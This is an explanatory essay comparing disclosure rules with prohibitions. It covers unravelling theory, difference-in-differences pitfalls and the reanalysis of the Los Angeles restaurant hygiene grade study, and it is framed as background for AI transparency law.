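# Disclosure rules and prohibitions: how each works, what the evidence shows, and what it means for AI transparency law

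## What disclosure rules and prohibitions are, and how their effects are measured

Disclosure rules and prohibitions are two of the main legal tools governments use to change how firms behave. A disclosure rule requires a firm to publish specified information but leaves the underlying conduct lawful. A prohibition forbids a substance, product or practice, either outright or above a set limit, and punishes breaches. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) gives an example of each from food. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires calorie counts on menus, but a restaurant may still sell a 1,500-calorie burger if the menu lists the calories. The paper treats mercury in food as a case for a ban, because people would respond to a label in different ways and some would keep eating the mercury.

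The choice between disclosure and prohibition matters for AI law, where legislators have so far relied mainly on disclosure. Most evidence on how well either works comes from older fields such as restaurant hygiene, food labelling, company accounts and pollution, and even there few studies compare the two directly. Some governments have tried to reduce obesity with labels and others with taxes or bans, but Weil and colleagues wrote that little was known about which worked better.

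### Between publishing and forbidding

Every disclosure rule includes a small prohibition, since a firm that stays silent or files a false report breaks the law. The nominal fine under the US law on toxic releases was $25,000 per violation when Fung, Graham and Weil surveyed eighteen disclosure systems in *Full Disclosure* (2007). A disclosure rule penalizes a firm for failing to report its conduct truthfully, while a prohibition penalizes the conduct itself.

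Several familiar rules fall between disclosure rules and prohibitions. A warning leaves the product on sale, as a disclosure rule does, but an official has already drawn the conclusion for the buyer. For instance, the US Child Safety Protection Act of 1994 requires choking-hazard labels on balls, balloons and marbles, which give parents an instruction without the facts behind it. A limit prohibits only what exceeds a set amount, such as the amount of dust a factory may put in the air. A licensing rule prohibits an activity until a regulator permits it. Nobody may sell a new medicine, for example, until a regulator has reviewed the evidence. The regulator can then attach conditions to the licence, which may include publishing information.

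Reports that go only to a regulator are an unusual form of disclosure because they have a single reader. A "reader" here is anyone who can use disclosed information to reward or punish the firm, such as a customer, an investor, a neighbour, a journalist, a rival or a regulator. Early American factory laws, for example, made employers keep records of injuries for the government, not for workers. If the regulator is overworked or lacks the power to act, the report has no effect. American workers got their own disclosure rule only in 1983, when the federal workplace safety agency made employers tell workers about the hazardous chemicals they handled. By then, many of the same workplaces were already subject to safety standards and to compulsory injury insurance, with premiums that depended partly on the employer's accident record. New rules tend to be added to old ones in this way, which makes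 it hard to tell afterwards which rule had which effect.

A manager knows whether a plant complies with a safety standard, but under a disclosure rule the manager has to guess how readers will react. Fung and colleagues point out that readers and firms are both free not to act on the information.

### Information gaps and harms to third parties

Governments usually adopt disclosure rules or prohibitions either because buyers cannot tell what they are buying or because a product harms people who did not buy it.

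The economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to illustrate the first difficulty. Suppose half the cars are sound and worth $10,000, half are bad and worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer about $7,000. At that price the owners of sound cars keep them, so the share of bad cars on the market rises and the offer falls towards $4,000. Honest sellers lose, and so do buyers who would have paid for a good car. A rule that makes sellers publish each car's repair history addresses the cause directly, because it informs the people spending the money, who have every reason to use the information. Some economists doubt that a law is needed even here, since buyers may treat silence as bad news, which would push sellers of good cars to disclose voluntarily. But once information is public, anyone can use it without paying, so whoever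 gathers it captures only part of its value and markets tend to produce too little of it.

An externality is a harm that falls on people who are not party to the transaction. For example, a paint factory may release solvent that people downwind breathe. Customers who know how much solvent the factory releases may still buy its paint because it is cheaper and they do not breathe the solvent themselves. In such cases, disclosure can help only if it reaches people who care about the harm and can put pressure on the firm, such as neighbours who can fight a permit or investors who fear a lawsuit.

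Ronald Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost" offers the best argument for reducing harm indirectly, through disclosure. If the people harmed know about the pollution and can bargain with the polluter at little cost, the two sides can reach a deal that leaves both better off. A disclosure rule informs people but does not lower the cost of bargaining, which is enormous for ten thousand households living among forty factories. Christensen, Hail and Leuz's *Adoption of CSR and Sustainability Reporting Standards* takes a similarly mixed view of company reports about social and environmental conduct. Such reports could make it easier for influential groups to press firms over externalities, but the harmful activity may also move abroad or to private firms that do not have to report. A prohibition does not require the people harmed to read reports or bargain, because the state acts for them, but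 the penalty and the chance of detection must be large enough to deter polluters.

Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, note that firms often publish information voluntarily when they benefit from doing so, so a main economic case for requiring disclosure is that some information is worth more to society than to the firm. Yet in the large literature they reviewed, they found very little evidence on effects beyond the individual firm.

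### Where disclosure law came from

Compulsory disclosure in the US dates back at least to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which required accurate labels on packaged food that crossed state lines. In 1913 Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, argued that companies should have to publish their profits and losses so that insiders could not deceive investors. His line about sunlight being the best of disinfectants is still widely quoted in the field. After the crash of 1929, Congress took up the idea in the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which made publicly traded companies report their assets and liabilities at regular intervals and in a standard form. That system remains the core of American securities regulation.

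After a chemical accident at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, Congress passed the next landmark disclosure law in 1986. It required manufacturers to report their releases of toxic pollutants for each factory and each chemical. Nutrition labels followed in 1990. Fung and colleagues call such rules "targeted transparency" to distinguish them from laws such as the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which open the government's existing files to the public to promote openness in general. A targeted rule makes a company or agency produce standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices for a defined purpose, such as reducing injuries or fraud. Fung and colleagues counted 133 new federal rules of this type between 1996 and 2005. Almost a quarter concerned finance, about as many concerned consumer products, and only about 7% concerned the environment.

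In most of the cases studied, legislators adopted disclosure rules after a crisis, often as a last-minute compromise and usually without knowing that colleagues in other fields were doing the same. Laws passed in the middle of a scandal are difficult to evaluate, so this history affects the evidence on how well disclosure works.

### Difference-in-differences

If accidents fall after a law takes effect, they might have fallen anyway. Most studies of disclosure rules and prohibitions deal with this by using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group. In an invented example, State A makes factories publish their accident records and State B does not. The figures are accidents per 1,000 workers per year.

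| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (factories must publish) | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| State B (no such law) | 20 | 15 | −5 |

Accidents fell by ten per 1,000 workers in the state with the law. They also fell by five per 1,000 in State B, which had no such law, perhaps because machines got safer everywhere. Subtracting State B's change gives an estimated effect of (30 − 40) − (15 − 20) = −5, or five accidents prevented per 1,000 workers.

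That answer depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the law, State A's rate would have fallen by the same amount as State B's. Researchers can't check this directly because they can't observe what would have happened in State A without the law, so they usually look at whether the two states' rates moved together in earlier years. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, warn that such checks often have low statistical power, so they can easily miss a divergence large enough to matter.

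The result also depends on the choice of scale. In the table, both states' accident rates fell by exactly a quarter, so a researcher who assumes parallel trends in percentages will conclude from the same four numbers that the law did nothing. Trends that are parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another (*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, 2025). The researcher can't determine the right scale from the numbers alone and needs to know why accidents were falling.

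The method also requires that firms did not change their behavior before the law began, but with disclosure rules they sometimes do. Executives at some large chemical companies promised to cut toxic releases by up to 90% before the first public reports under the 1986 law came out. If State A's factories clean up a year early, the "before" figure is already low and the estimate comes out too small. The estimate can also come out too large. If State A's most dangerous work moves to State B, accidents fall in A and rise in B, and the subtraction counts the same accidents twice as a benefit.

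Scandals also make a law's effects hard to measure, as Leuz and Wysocki illustrate with Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses. Investors grew suspicious and companies tried to reassure them at about the same time that Congress was tightening the reporting rules. A comparison group can separate the law's effects from the scandal's only if its firms faced the same suspicion but were not subject to the new law, and such firms are rare.

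Researchers therefore run placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where the law should have no effect to check whether it finds one anyway. In one version, they pretend that State A's law began three years early. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that an apparent effect before enactment suggests that something other than the law is at work. In another version, which Athey and Imbens (2016) describe in *The State of Applied Econometrics*, researchers keep the true date but study an outcome that the policy is known not to affect, so the right answer is zero. For the factory law, that outcome might be road accidents.

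The best-known placebo test examined the difference-in-differences method itself. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2002), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, took data on American women's wages from 1979 to 1999 and repeatedly assigned an imaginary law to 25 randomly chosen states, with a random starting year between 1985 and 1995. A sound procedure should find a statistically significant effect about 5% of the time, by chance, but the usual one did so in as many as 45% of the runs. A state's wages in one year are much like its wages the year before, so twenty years of data contain far less independent information than the standard formula assumes, and the margins of error come out too narrow. Of 65 published papers open to the problem, only five had tried to correct for it. The three economists' preferred remedy was to trust a real law's estimate only if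 it stands out from the spread of estimates for imaginary laws. Older studies that draw very confident conclusions from long runs of yearly data therefore deserve some suspicion.

A more recent worry concerns laws that take effect in different years in different places. The standard regression then uses early adopters as part of the comparison group for late ones. If the law's benefit is still growing in the early states, the regression subtracts that growth as if it were a background trend. In bad cases, a law that helped everywhere can appear to have done harm. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, collected 1,430 such estimates from 116 economics papers and compared the standard method with newer ones that avoid this fault. The estimate changed sign in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, but it both changed sign and differed by a statistically significant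 amount in only 2.8% to 3.9%. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, ran the same check on two business-school journals and found sign changes in 18.0% to 25.1% of comparisons. Much of the research on disclosure appears in business journals, so the higher range is probably the better guide, even though it comes from fewer than thirty papers. The literature is still useful, but these sign changes are a reason not to rely on any single study.

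### When nobody kept records

These methods all need a figure from before the law, and for disclosure rules there often isn't one. The 1986 law made companies set up systems to measure and add up their toxic releases, often for the first time. Ten years later, reported releases had halved, but many plants have no figures from before the law, so no one can tell whether their releases were already falling. Some sudden drops also came from changes in how companies estimated their releases, without a matching change in what left the plant. Exempt facilities, such as power stations and mines under early versions of the rule, can't serve as a comparison group because they didn't have to report their releases.

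The problem is smaller when someone was already recording the information before the disclosure rule took effect. Public companies kept accounts for their own managers before they had to show them to investors, and health inspectors record their findings whether or not restaurants have to post them. The most convincing studies tend to use records that the rule did not create, such as hospital admissions. With prohibitions, the records may instead get worse after the law takes effect, because people who continue a forbidden practice have good reason to hide it.

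Leuz and Wysocki want legislators to plan for the problem. A new rule could start on different dates for different firms, or apply only to firms above a certain size. It could also require firms to keep data showing what they would have reported under the old rule. Legislators tend to resist staggered dates as arbitrary and unfair to the firms that go first.

### Reports, prices and the harm itself

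Studies also differ in what they count as a result. Reported outcomes, such as tonnes released, accidents declared or posted grades, are the easiest to collect, but they can improve even if nothing at the company has changed. Even honest reports are hard to interpret, because common measures of the quality of a company's reporting also reflect its performance. Leuz and Wysocki judged that accounting research had not yet found a satisfactory way to separate the two.

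Prices are the next easiest to measure. Stock exchanges record them to the minute, which is partly why so much research on securities law uses them. But investors begin to price in a law when they hear of it, or even earlier, so a comparison around the date it takes effect can miss the whole reaction. A fall in a polluter's share price is evidence of what investors expect, but people living downwind are no better off until the factory changes something.

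A real effect is a change in conduct or in the harm itself, not in what firms report or in prices. In 2015 Leuz and Wysocki listed evidence on real effects among the things the field still lacked. Conduct can also change without reducing the harm. Fung and colleagues imagine shoppers who read the new nutrition labels and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, or who choose biscuits with less of both but eat enough extra to cancel the gain. The labels would have changed what people buy, and perhaps what manufacturers bake, without achieving the law's purpose of reducing heart disease.

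## How publishing information can change what a firm does

Disclosure rules work through a chain of steps that Fung and colleagues call the action cycle. The firm measures its conduct and publishes the result. Readers then have to notice the information, understand it and act on it. Their action has to hurt the firm enough that it changes its conduct, not just its report. The changed conduct appears in the next report, and the cycle repeats as readers respond to that. A nutrition label that changes what people buy but doesn't reduce heart disease has failed near the end of this chain.

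A study of eight American disclosure systems counts a rule as effective only if firms respond in ways that significantly advance the law's purpose. It rated how far the information had become part of the everyday decisions of readers and of firms. Only company accounts and restaurant hygiene grades rated high for both groups. The law on plant closures rated lowest for employers. It gives workers sixty days' notice of a decision that managers usually made long before, so the workers' reaction comes too late to change it.

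### Whether firms would publish without a rule

A firm with good news has a reason to publish it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman (in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom separately argued that firms with mediocre news may have to publish it too. In their models a seller can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie. Milgrom's 2008 review, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, calls these situations persuasion games because sellers use verifiable information to influence what buyers do.

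Suppose five sellers each offer a heater, worth £100, £200, £300, £400 and £500 to a buyer. Buyers know these values but not which heater is which, so if a heater has no published test results, they pay the average value of all the heaters without published results.

| Heaters without published results | Price buyers pay for them | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| £100, £200, £300, £400, £500 | £300 | Sellers of the £400 and £500 heaters |
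| £100, £200, £300 | £200 | Seller of the £300 heater |
| £100, £200 | £150 | Seller of the £200 heater |
| £100 | £100 | Nobody |

Each time a seller of better heaters publishes, the price of heaters from sellers who haven't published falls, which gives the next-best seller a reason to publish too. Eventually buyers assume that any seller who doesn't publish has the worst heaters. Economists call this unravelling. If it always happened, buyers would learn nothing new from a disclosure rule.

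Unravelling needs several conditions that real markets often lack. Publishing must cost nothing. If testing a heater and publishing the result costs £60, the seller of the £200 heater would be left with £140, less than the £150 they could get by staying silent, so the sellers of the two worst heaters stay silent. Buyers must also be sure that the seller has the information. A factory that has never measured its emissions can stay silent without admitting anything, and a manager who suspects they are high has a reason not to measure them.

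Sellers also need a common way to measure what they disclose. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, points out that buyers could not compare cars if every carmaker measured fuel economy differently, and that creating a standard may not be profitable for any single carmaker. Finally, buyers have to care about what is hidden, so unravelling may never start for an externality, such as a paint factory's solvent.

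Even when these conditions hold, many people are too trusting when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who revealed nothing. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs.

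If buyers of the invented heaters were as trusting and paid £250 for one without results, the sellers of the £100 and £200 heaters would withhold their results, and their customers would overpay by £100 on average. Outside the laboratory, people get quick feedback on a bad meal but seldom on a rare accident or a slow disease, so unravelling is probably least reliable for the risks that worry legislators most.

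Purchases of salad dressing in the United States provide some evidence. Makers of low-fat dressings often advertised their fat content before any law required it. Craswell, citing work by Alan Mathios, reports that the market share of high-fat dressings had been slipping slowly and began to fall much faster in 1994, when the labelling rules took effect. If shoppers had already taken the other brands' silence as bad news, compulsory labels should have made little difference. Something else in 1994 could have caused the faster fall, but nobody has found a plausible candidate.

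### Readers who notice, understand and can act

According to Fung and colleagues, people use published information if it is valuable to them, reaches them when and where they make the decision, and is easy enough to understand. Someone buying a house may care a great deal about toxic releases from a nearby factory, but the figures are in a government database and the estate agent does not mention them. American employers must provide safety sheets on hazardous chemicals, which are available where workers need them. But workers in one study that Fung and colleagues cite understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained, and even a worker who understands the whole sheet may have no other job to go to.

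Experts do not always read disclosures closely either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many large institutions bought complicated mortgage securities but made little use of the disclosures that came with them.

Published information can change what a firm does even when few of its customers read it. Since 1975 American lenders have had to publish data on their mortgage lending, which now include borrowers' race and income. Few people applying for a mortgage look at these data, but community groups and economists used them to document racial discrimination and then pressed banks to lend more fairly. Banks had little reason to notice such patterns in day-to-day business, but they became highly sensitive to them when they wanted to merge, because they then had to show that they met federal requirements on lending to local communities. The groups had far fewer members than the banks had customers,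 but they could threaten a merger. Weil and colleagues caution that such groups' aims may differ from those of the people they speak for.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are the best-known sceptics of mandated disclosure. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) treats it as a general failure, largely because so many readers drop out along the way. They also point to the number of disclosures. Ryan Bubb, reviewing their work, compares this problem to overgrazing on common land, because each new disclosure reduces the attention people pay to earlier ones.

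Craswell agrees with most of their criticisms but thinks they count partial success as failure. In one study they cite, only 22% of people could work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of low-carb bread. That is a poor result if the aim was to teach everyone about nutrition, but 22% may be enough to worry a baker. Specialists use the term "n percent problem" for the question of what share of readers a disclosure can fail before it counts as a failure. For a rule meant to change firms' conduct, the answer depends on how much money the firm could lose because of the readers who do understand.

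### When the loss exceeds the cost of changing

A firm that cares only about profit will change its conduct if

customers × share who notice × share of those who leave × profit lost on each > cost of changing.

Take a firm with 200,000 customers that would have to spend £100,000 to make its product safer (all the figures here are invented). A new law makes it publish its accident record. If 5% of customers notice, 20% of those leave, and the firm loses a £40 margin on each, then the amount at stake is

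200,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × £40 = £80,000.

The firm loses 2,000 customers but doesn't fix the product, because losing them costs less than fixing it. If 10% of customers notice, the firm stands to lose £160,000, so it pays for the improvement. Fixing the product becomes cheaper than losing customers once more than 6.25% of them notice.

Because of this threshold, a rule can seem useless until a small improvement makes it work. Raising the share of customers who notice the disclosure from 1% to 6% would not change the product, but raising it to 7% would make it safer. The example also supports Craswell's objection to the sceptics. At 10%, nine in ten customers ignore the disclosure and only 2% of all customers would leave, yet everyone would get a safer product. A firm with half as many customers and the same £100,000 bill would not make the product safer even at 10%, because it would have only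 £80,000 at stake.

The condition doesn't include the harm. Even if the firm's conduct costs its neighbours £5 million a year, the firm still compares £80,000 with £100,000, unless the neighbours or someone acting for them can make it pay. Legislators can design a clearer label, but they can't dictate how many people will read it or care. Under a prohibition, the equivalent amount is the chance of detection times the penalty, and legislators can at least set the penalty directly.

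The left side of the condition can even be negative. In the 1980s the US Federal Trade Commission considered making lenders disclose how harshly they collected debts. According to Craswell, it decided that lenders were unlikely to compete on leniency, because the borrowers most attracted to a lenient lender would be those who expected to default. A lender that improved its terms and published them might have gained customers but lost money. The commission prohibited the worst practices and required no disclosure about the rest. It never tried disclosure, so nobody can be sure that disclosure would have failed, but the argument applies wherever the customers who care most about a safeguard are also the most expensive to serve.

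Managers also have to connect the lost sales with the disclosure. Fung and colleagues imagine a cereal maker that blames falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers are reacting to the sugar content on the label. A chemical company might interpret bad publicity as a demand for lower emissions in general when its neighbours are worried only about carcinogens. Even a firm that understands its readers may be slow to respond. Carmakers with poor rollover ratings often needed three or four years to produce a new design.

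When a firm does respond, a profit-seeking one will produce a more flattering report instead of a better product if the report costs less and satisfies customers just as well. Partial disclosure can also misdirect effort. Weil and colleagues note that hospitals made to publish some measures of patient safety may let unreported risks grow or discourage high-risk patients from coming.

### Better choices and better products

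A disclosure rule can help people choose among products already on sale, or it can give sellers a reason to offer better ones. Craswell calls these static and dynamic effects. They require different things of readers, and a rule can achieve either without the other.

To have a static effect, a disclosure must bring buyers' beliefs about a product closer to the truth. Craswell writes *s* for a product's true safety and *r* for buyers' estimate of it, so the goal is *r* = *s*. A dynamic effect depends on how much that estimate changes when the product changes. If a seller improves safety by a small amount, buyers should raise their estimate by the same amount (∂*r*/∂*s* = 1). If they raise it by less, the seller doesn't get full credit for the improvement and will invest too little in safety. If they raise it by more, the seller will invest too much.

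Suppose, again with invented figures, that four heaters in every thousand catch fire, and a warning raises buyers' estimate from two per thousand to the correct four. The warning is a complete static success. If the maker then halves the true rate to two but buyers lower their estimate only to 3.5, the maker gets credit for a quarter of the improvement and may decide that it wasn't worth the money. Other buyers might wrongly believe that ten heaters in a thousand catch fire and lower their estimate to eight after the improvement. Their estimate is far too high both before and after, but it falls by as much as the true rate does, so the maker has exactly the right incentive.

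Surveys of what readers understand can't settle whether a disclosure rule has changed firms' conduct. Drivers, for example, can choose a more economical car without knowing how the government measures miles per gallon. To find out whether firms have changed their products, researchers need to measure the products themselves.

The two effects can also conflict. Craswell imagines a law requiring the same sodium warning on every packaged food. Some shoppers would learn that sodium is more dangerous than they had thought, but identical warnings might make them less aware of differences between brands. In that case, manufacturers would have less reason to cut sodium. A label comparing brands could push manufacturers to compete on sodium, but it might also persuade shoppers that they can safely eat a lot of any food marked "low sodium".

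Cigarettes provide some of the better evidence for a dynamic effect, because information about tar and nicotine was available in some periods but not others. Popular magazines published figures for each brand from about 1950 to 1954. Figures were available again from 1958 to 1960, mostly in advertisements, and have been available in some form since 1964. Average tar and nicotine levels typically fell when the figures were available and stopped falling when they were not. Attitudes to smoking shifted more or less steadily throughout, so they can't easily explain this pattern. However, some of the disclosures were voluntary, so the pattern is better evidence that information influences manufacturers than that compulsion does. Low-tar cigarettes were also still dangerous, and lower tar levels don't show that people smoked less, which would have been a static effect.

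### Routes that need no customer

Firms sometimes change before any customer has seen the information, or when hardly any customers would care. One reason is that a disclosure rule may force managers to learn about their own business. According to Fung and colleagues, when the 1986 law on toxic releases made chief executives sign their companies' reports, some told researchers that they had focused on total pollution for the first time. Learning about a problem probably works best when the improvement is cheap, such as stopping a leak that also wastes raw material, because it does not make the problem cheaper to fix.

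Published figures also let managers compare their plant with others. A release of fifty tonnes may seem normal until a rival with the same process reports twenty. The evidence for this effect comes mainly from pollution reporting. Business customers can compare plants too. Fung and colleagues judged that data on workplace chemicals had little influence on workers' decisions but a moderate influence on manufacturers' choice of suppliers.

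Disclosure can also change what firms do by making them fear tougher enforcement or new laws. Officials used the toxic release data to decide where to enforce existing pollution laws, so a plant with high figures could expect more inspections. An industry with bad figures can also expect calls for a stricter law, and its members may act early in the hope of preventing one. Some of this happens before publication. Weil and colleagues cite research in which water agencies that had to disclose contaminants in drinking water took steps in advance. But if firms act because they fear a prohibition, part of the improvement is due to that threat. The same disclosure rule might achieve much less in a country where nobody expects the government to follow it up.

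Finally, people may dislike admitting things in public. In a 2014 review of the psychology of disclosure, George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman concluded that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive the information but significantly changes the behaviour of those who provide it. They called one version of this the "telltale heart effect", after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart beating. Managers may overestimate how closely the public is reading. In the accident example, a manager who expects 10% of customers to notice will spend the £100,000 even if only 5% would have. This helps explain how a disclosure can work with very few readers, but the fear may fade if several reports come out and nobody reacts.

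## Restaurant hygiene grades and whether they prevent illness

Many cities and countries make restaurants post their latest health inspection result at the door, often as a letter grade. Few disclosure rules suit their readers so well, because diners see the grade as they are deciding where to eat, understand it at a glance and can often go somewhere else. There is better evidence that grades change inspection scores and restaurants' sales than that they prevent illness. For years scholars treated the grades as the model of a disclosure rule that works, relying mainly on a study of Los Angeles that linked them to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Later work traced that fall to a salmonella outbreak and a fault in the statistical model.

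### From the inspection to the card in the window

Los Angeles County inspects each restaurant about twice a year, at random times. The inspector starts from 100 and subtracts a fixed number of points for each violation (Jin and Leslie 2003, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*). Food at the wrong temperature loses five points, signs of cockroaches three and a dirty toilet two. Since January 1998, the inspector has issued a card at the end of each visit. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. For scores below 70, the card shows the score itself.

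A restaurant with warm chicken, cockroaches and a dirty toilet would therefore score exactly 90 and get an A. Losing one more point would drop it to a B. Because diners see only the letter, falling from 90 to 89 matters far more to the owner than falling from 100 to 90.

Under an existing prohibition, the county could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation. Inspectors could do little about violations at other restaurants, because violations carried no fines (Jin and Leslie, 2005, *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards*). Before the cards were introduced, only about a quarter of restaurants would have earned an A.

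### The three findings from Los Angeles

In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county voted for grade cards in December and began issuing them in January 1998. Jin and Leslie used this sudden change to study what happens when customers learn inspection results that only inspectors and owners knew before.

Jin and Leslie first found that the average score rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 by the end of 1998, but much of that increase came from changes in the scoring rules. In July 1997, for example, inspectors stopped deducting points for their overall impression of a restaurant, which added about eight points. After allowing for such changes, Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points, or 5.3%, to compulsory cards. This estimate is mostly a before-and-after comparison, since every restaurant the county inspected after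 January 1998 got a card.

Jin and Leslie also found that customers responded to the grades. They matched inspections to confidential sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. The design is stronger here because inspections came at random times and restaurants still waiting for a card could serve as a comparison group.

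The third finding made the study famous. Jin and Leslie obtained California hospital records for 1995 to 1999 and picked out admissions for illnesses that almost always come from food. In 1998 these admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state. Using their full model, they estimated that the grade cards reduced such admissions by about 20%.

Jin and Leslie took the fall in hospital admissions as evidence that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. Inspectors might have become more lenient once a low score could drive customers away, but leniency would not have reduced admissions. Jin and Leslie also used the revenue data to check whether diners had moved to cleaner restaurants, and concluded that this could not explain the whole fall.

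Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grading after the Los Angeles study came out (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*). An online appendix (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2018) lists 44 jurisdictions that considered such rules, and in 27 of them someone cited the Los Angeles illness finding during the debate. Fung, Graham and Weil based much of their case for simple, well-timed disclosure on the finding. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who are sceptical of disclosure, at one point described it as an example of simplification that worked.

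### A salmonella outbreak that was already ending

Ho and colleagues came to re-examine the Los Angeles finding while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and the surrounding county. They assumed that grades would cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, but calculated that even an effect of that size would be hard to detect because admissions vary so much from year to year. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. They also collected data on laboratory-confirmed illnesses for 1990 to 2015 and salmonella cases back to 1964.

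The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which hit Southern California in the early 1990s. Investigators traced it mainly to contamination at one large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and five counties jointly warned the public about raw eggs. Cases peaked in 1994 and 1995 and then fell for several years. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, too late to show the rise. Their comparison group was the rest of California, including northern counties that had largely escaped the outbreak. Salmonella made up 61% of the foodborne admissions in their data, so the total largely followed its decline.

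Orange County, next to Los Angeles, has not graded restaurants in modern times. These are the two counties' reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people:

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles starts grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the year Los Angeles introduced grades, its salmonella rate fell by 20%. Orange County's fell by 41%.

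Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, although none had. The estimated effect of compulsory grading was about 27% fewer admissions in Los Angeles (a change of −0.31 in the logarithm of admissions) and about 24% fewer in the other counties (−0.28).

### The triple difference and the missing term

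Jin and Leslie had tried to guard against this kind of error with a second comparison. Restaurant hygiene should affect food poisoning but not ulcers or haemorrhoids. If admissions for all digestive disorders were changing in Los Angeles for some other reason, such as new hospital policies, admissions for these other disorders would change too. Combining the two comparisons gives a triple difference, which is one difference-in-differences minus another.

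Write *F* for the change in the logarithm of foodborne admissions after grading began and *D* for the same change in other digestive admissions. With Southern California as the comparison region, the effect of grading is

(*F* in Los Angeles − *F* in Southern California) − (*D* in Los Angeles − *D* in Southern California).

Ho and colleagues' figures for 1995 to 1999 give

(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.00 − (−0.01) = 0.01.

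The published figure, calculated without rounding at each step, is 0.02. Foodborne admissions fell by the same amount in both places, and other digestive admissions rose by almost the same amount in both, so there is almost no difference to attribute to the grades.

Jin and Leslie described this kind of comparison, but their regression did something slightly different. A full version, simplified to a single grading effect, is

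ln(admissions) = α + τ + β₁(LA × After) + β₂(Food × After) + γ(LA × After × Food).

Here α is a baseline for each area and type of illness, and τ is a trend over time that applies everywhere. "LA" equals 1 for observations in Los Angeles, "After" equals 1 for those after grading began, and "Food" equals 1 for those of foodborne illness. Each is 0 otherwise. γ is the effect of grading. The original regression left out β₂(Food × After), which lets foodborne illness follow its own trend outside Los Angeles.

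Without that term, the model has to use one trend for both types of illness in the comparison region. In Southern California foodborne admissions had changed by −0.19 and other digestive admissions by +0.09, so the model used their average, −0.05, for both:

(−0.20 − (−0.05)) − (0.09 − (−0.05)) = −0.15 − 0.14 = −0.29.

The published figure is −0.28, again because of rounding. The −0.05 appears in both brackets and cancels out, leaving −0.20 − 0.09, which involves only Los Angeles. The comparison region therefore barely affected the answer, even though the model appeared to compare Los Angeles with somewhere else. Ho and colleagues' own tables support this, since the original model gives −0.31 for compulsory grading whether the comparison region is the rest of California or just the south.

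The missing term accounts for only part of the result. When Ho and colleagues restored it but kept the original comparison region and list of diseases, the estimate shrank from −0.31 to −0.20 but remained statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect disappeared only when they also accounted for the outbreak. One way was to use Southern California as the comparison region. Another was to add campylobacter, a very common cause of food poisoning that the original list had left out. Adding it reduced the weight of salmonella and made the earlier trends in Los Angeles and the rest of the state similar.

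The zero estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an effect on illness. With Southern California as the comparison, the estimate for compulsory grading is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.10, which is compatible with a true reduction of up to about 18% or an increase of similar size. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is "little credible evidence" of an effect on foodborne illness, and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue and offered no evidence against them.

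The same research team published a second analysis with Los Angeles health officials in 2005, using a different list of diseases and reporting a fall of about 13%. Ho and colleagues found the same two problems in it, so it does not independently support the first analysis.

### What happened in New York and elsewhere

New York City is a useful second case because it scored inspections for five years before it began requiring restaurants to post letter grades in July 2010. Its inspectors add points for violations instead of subtracting them. As *Restaurant Inspection Reports as a Proxy Measure for Occupational Health and Safety* explains, 0 to 13 points earns an A, 14 to 27 a B and 28 or more a C.

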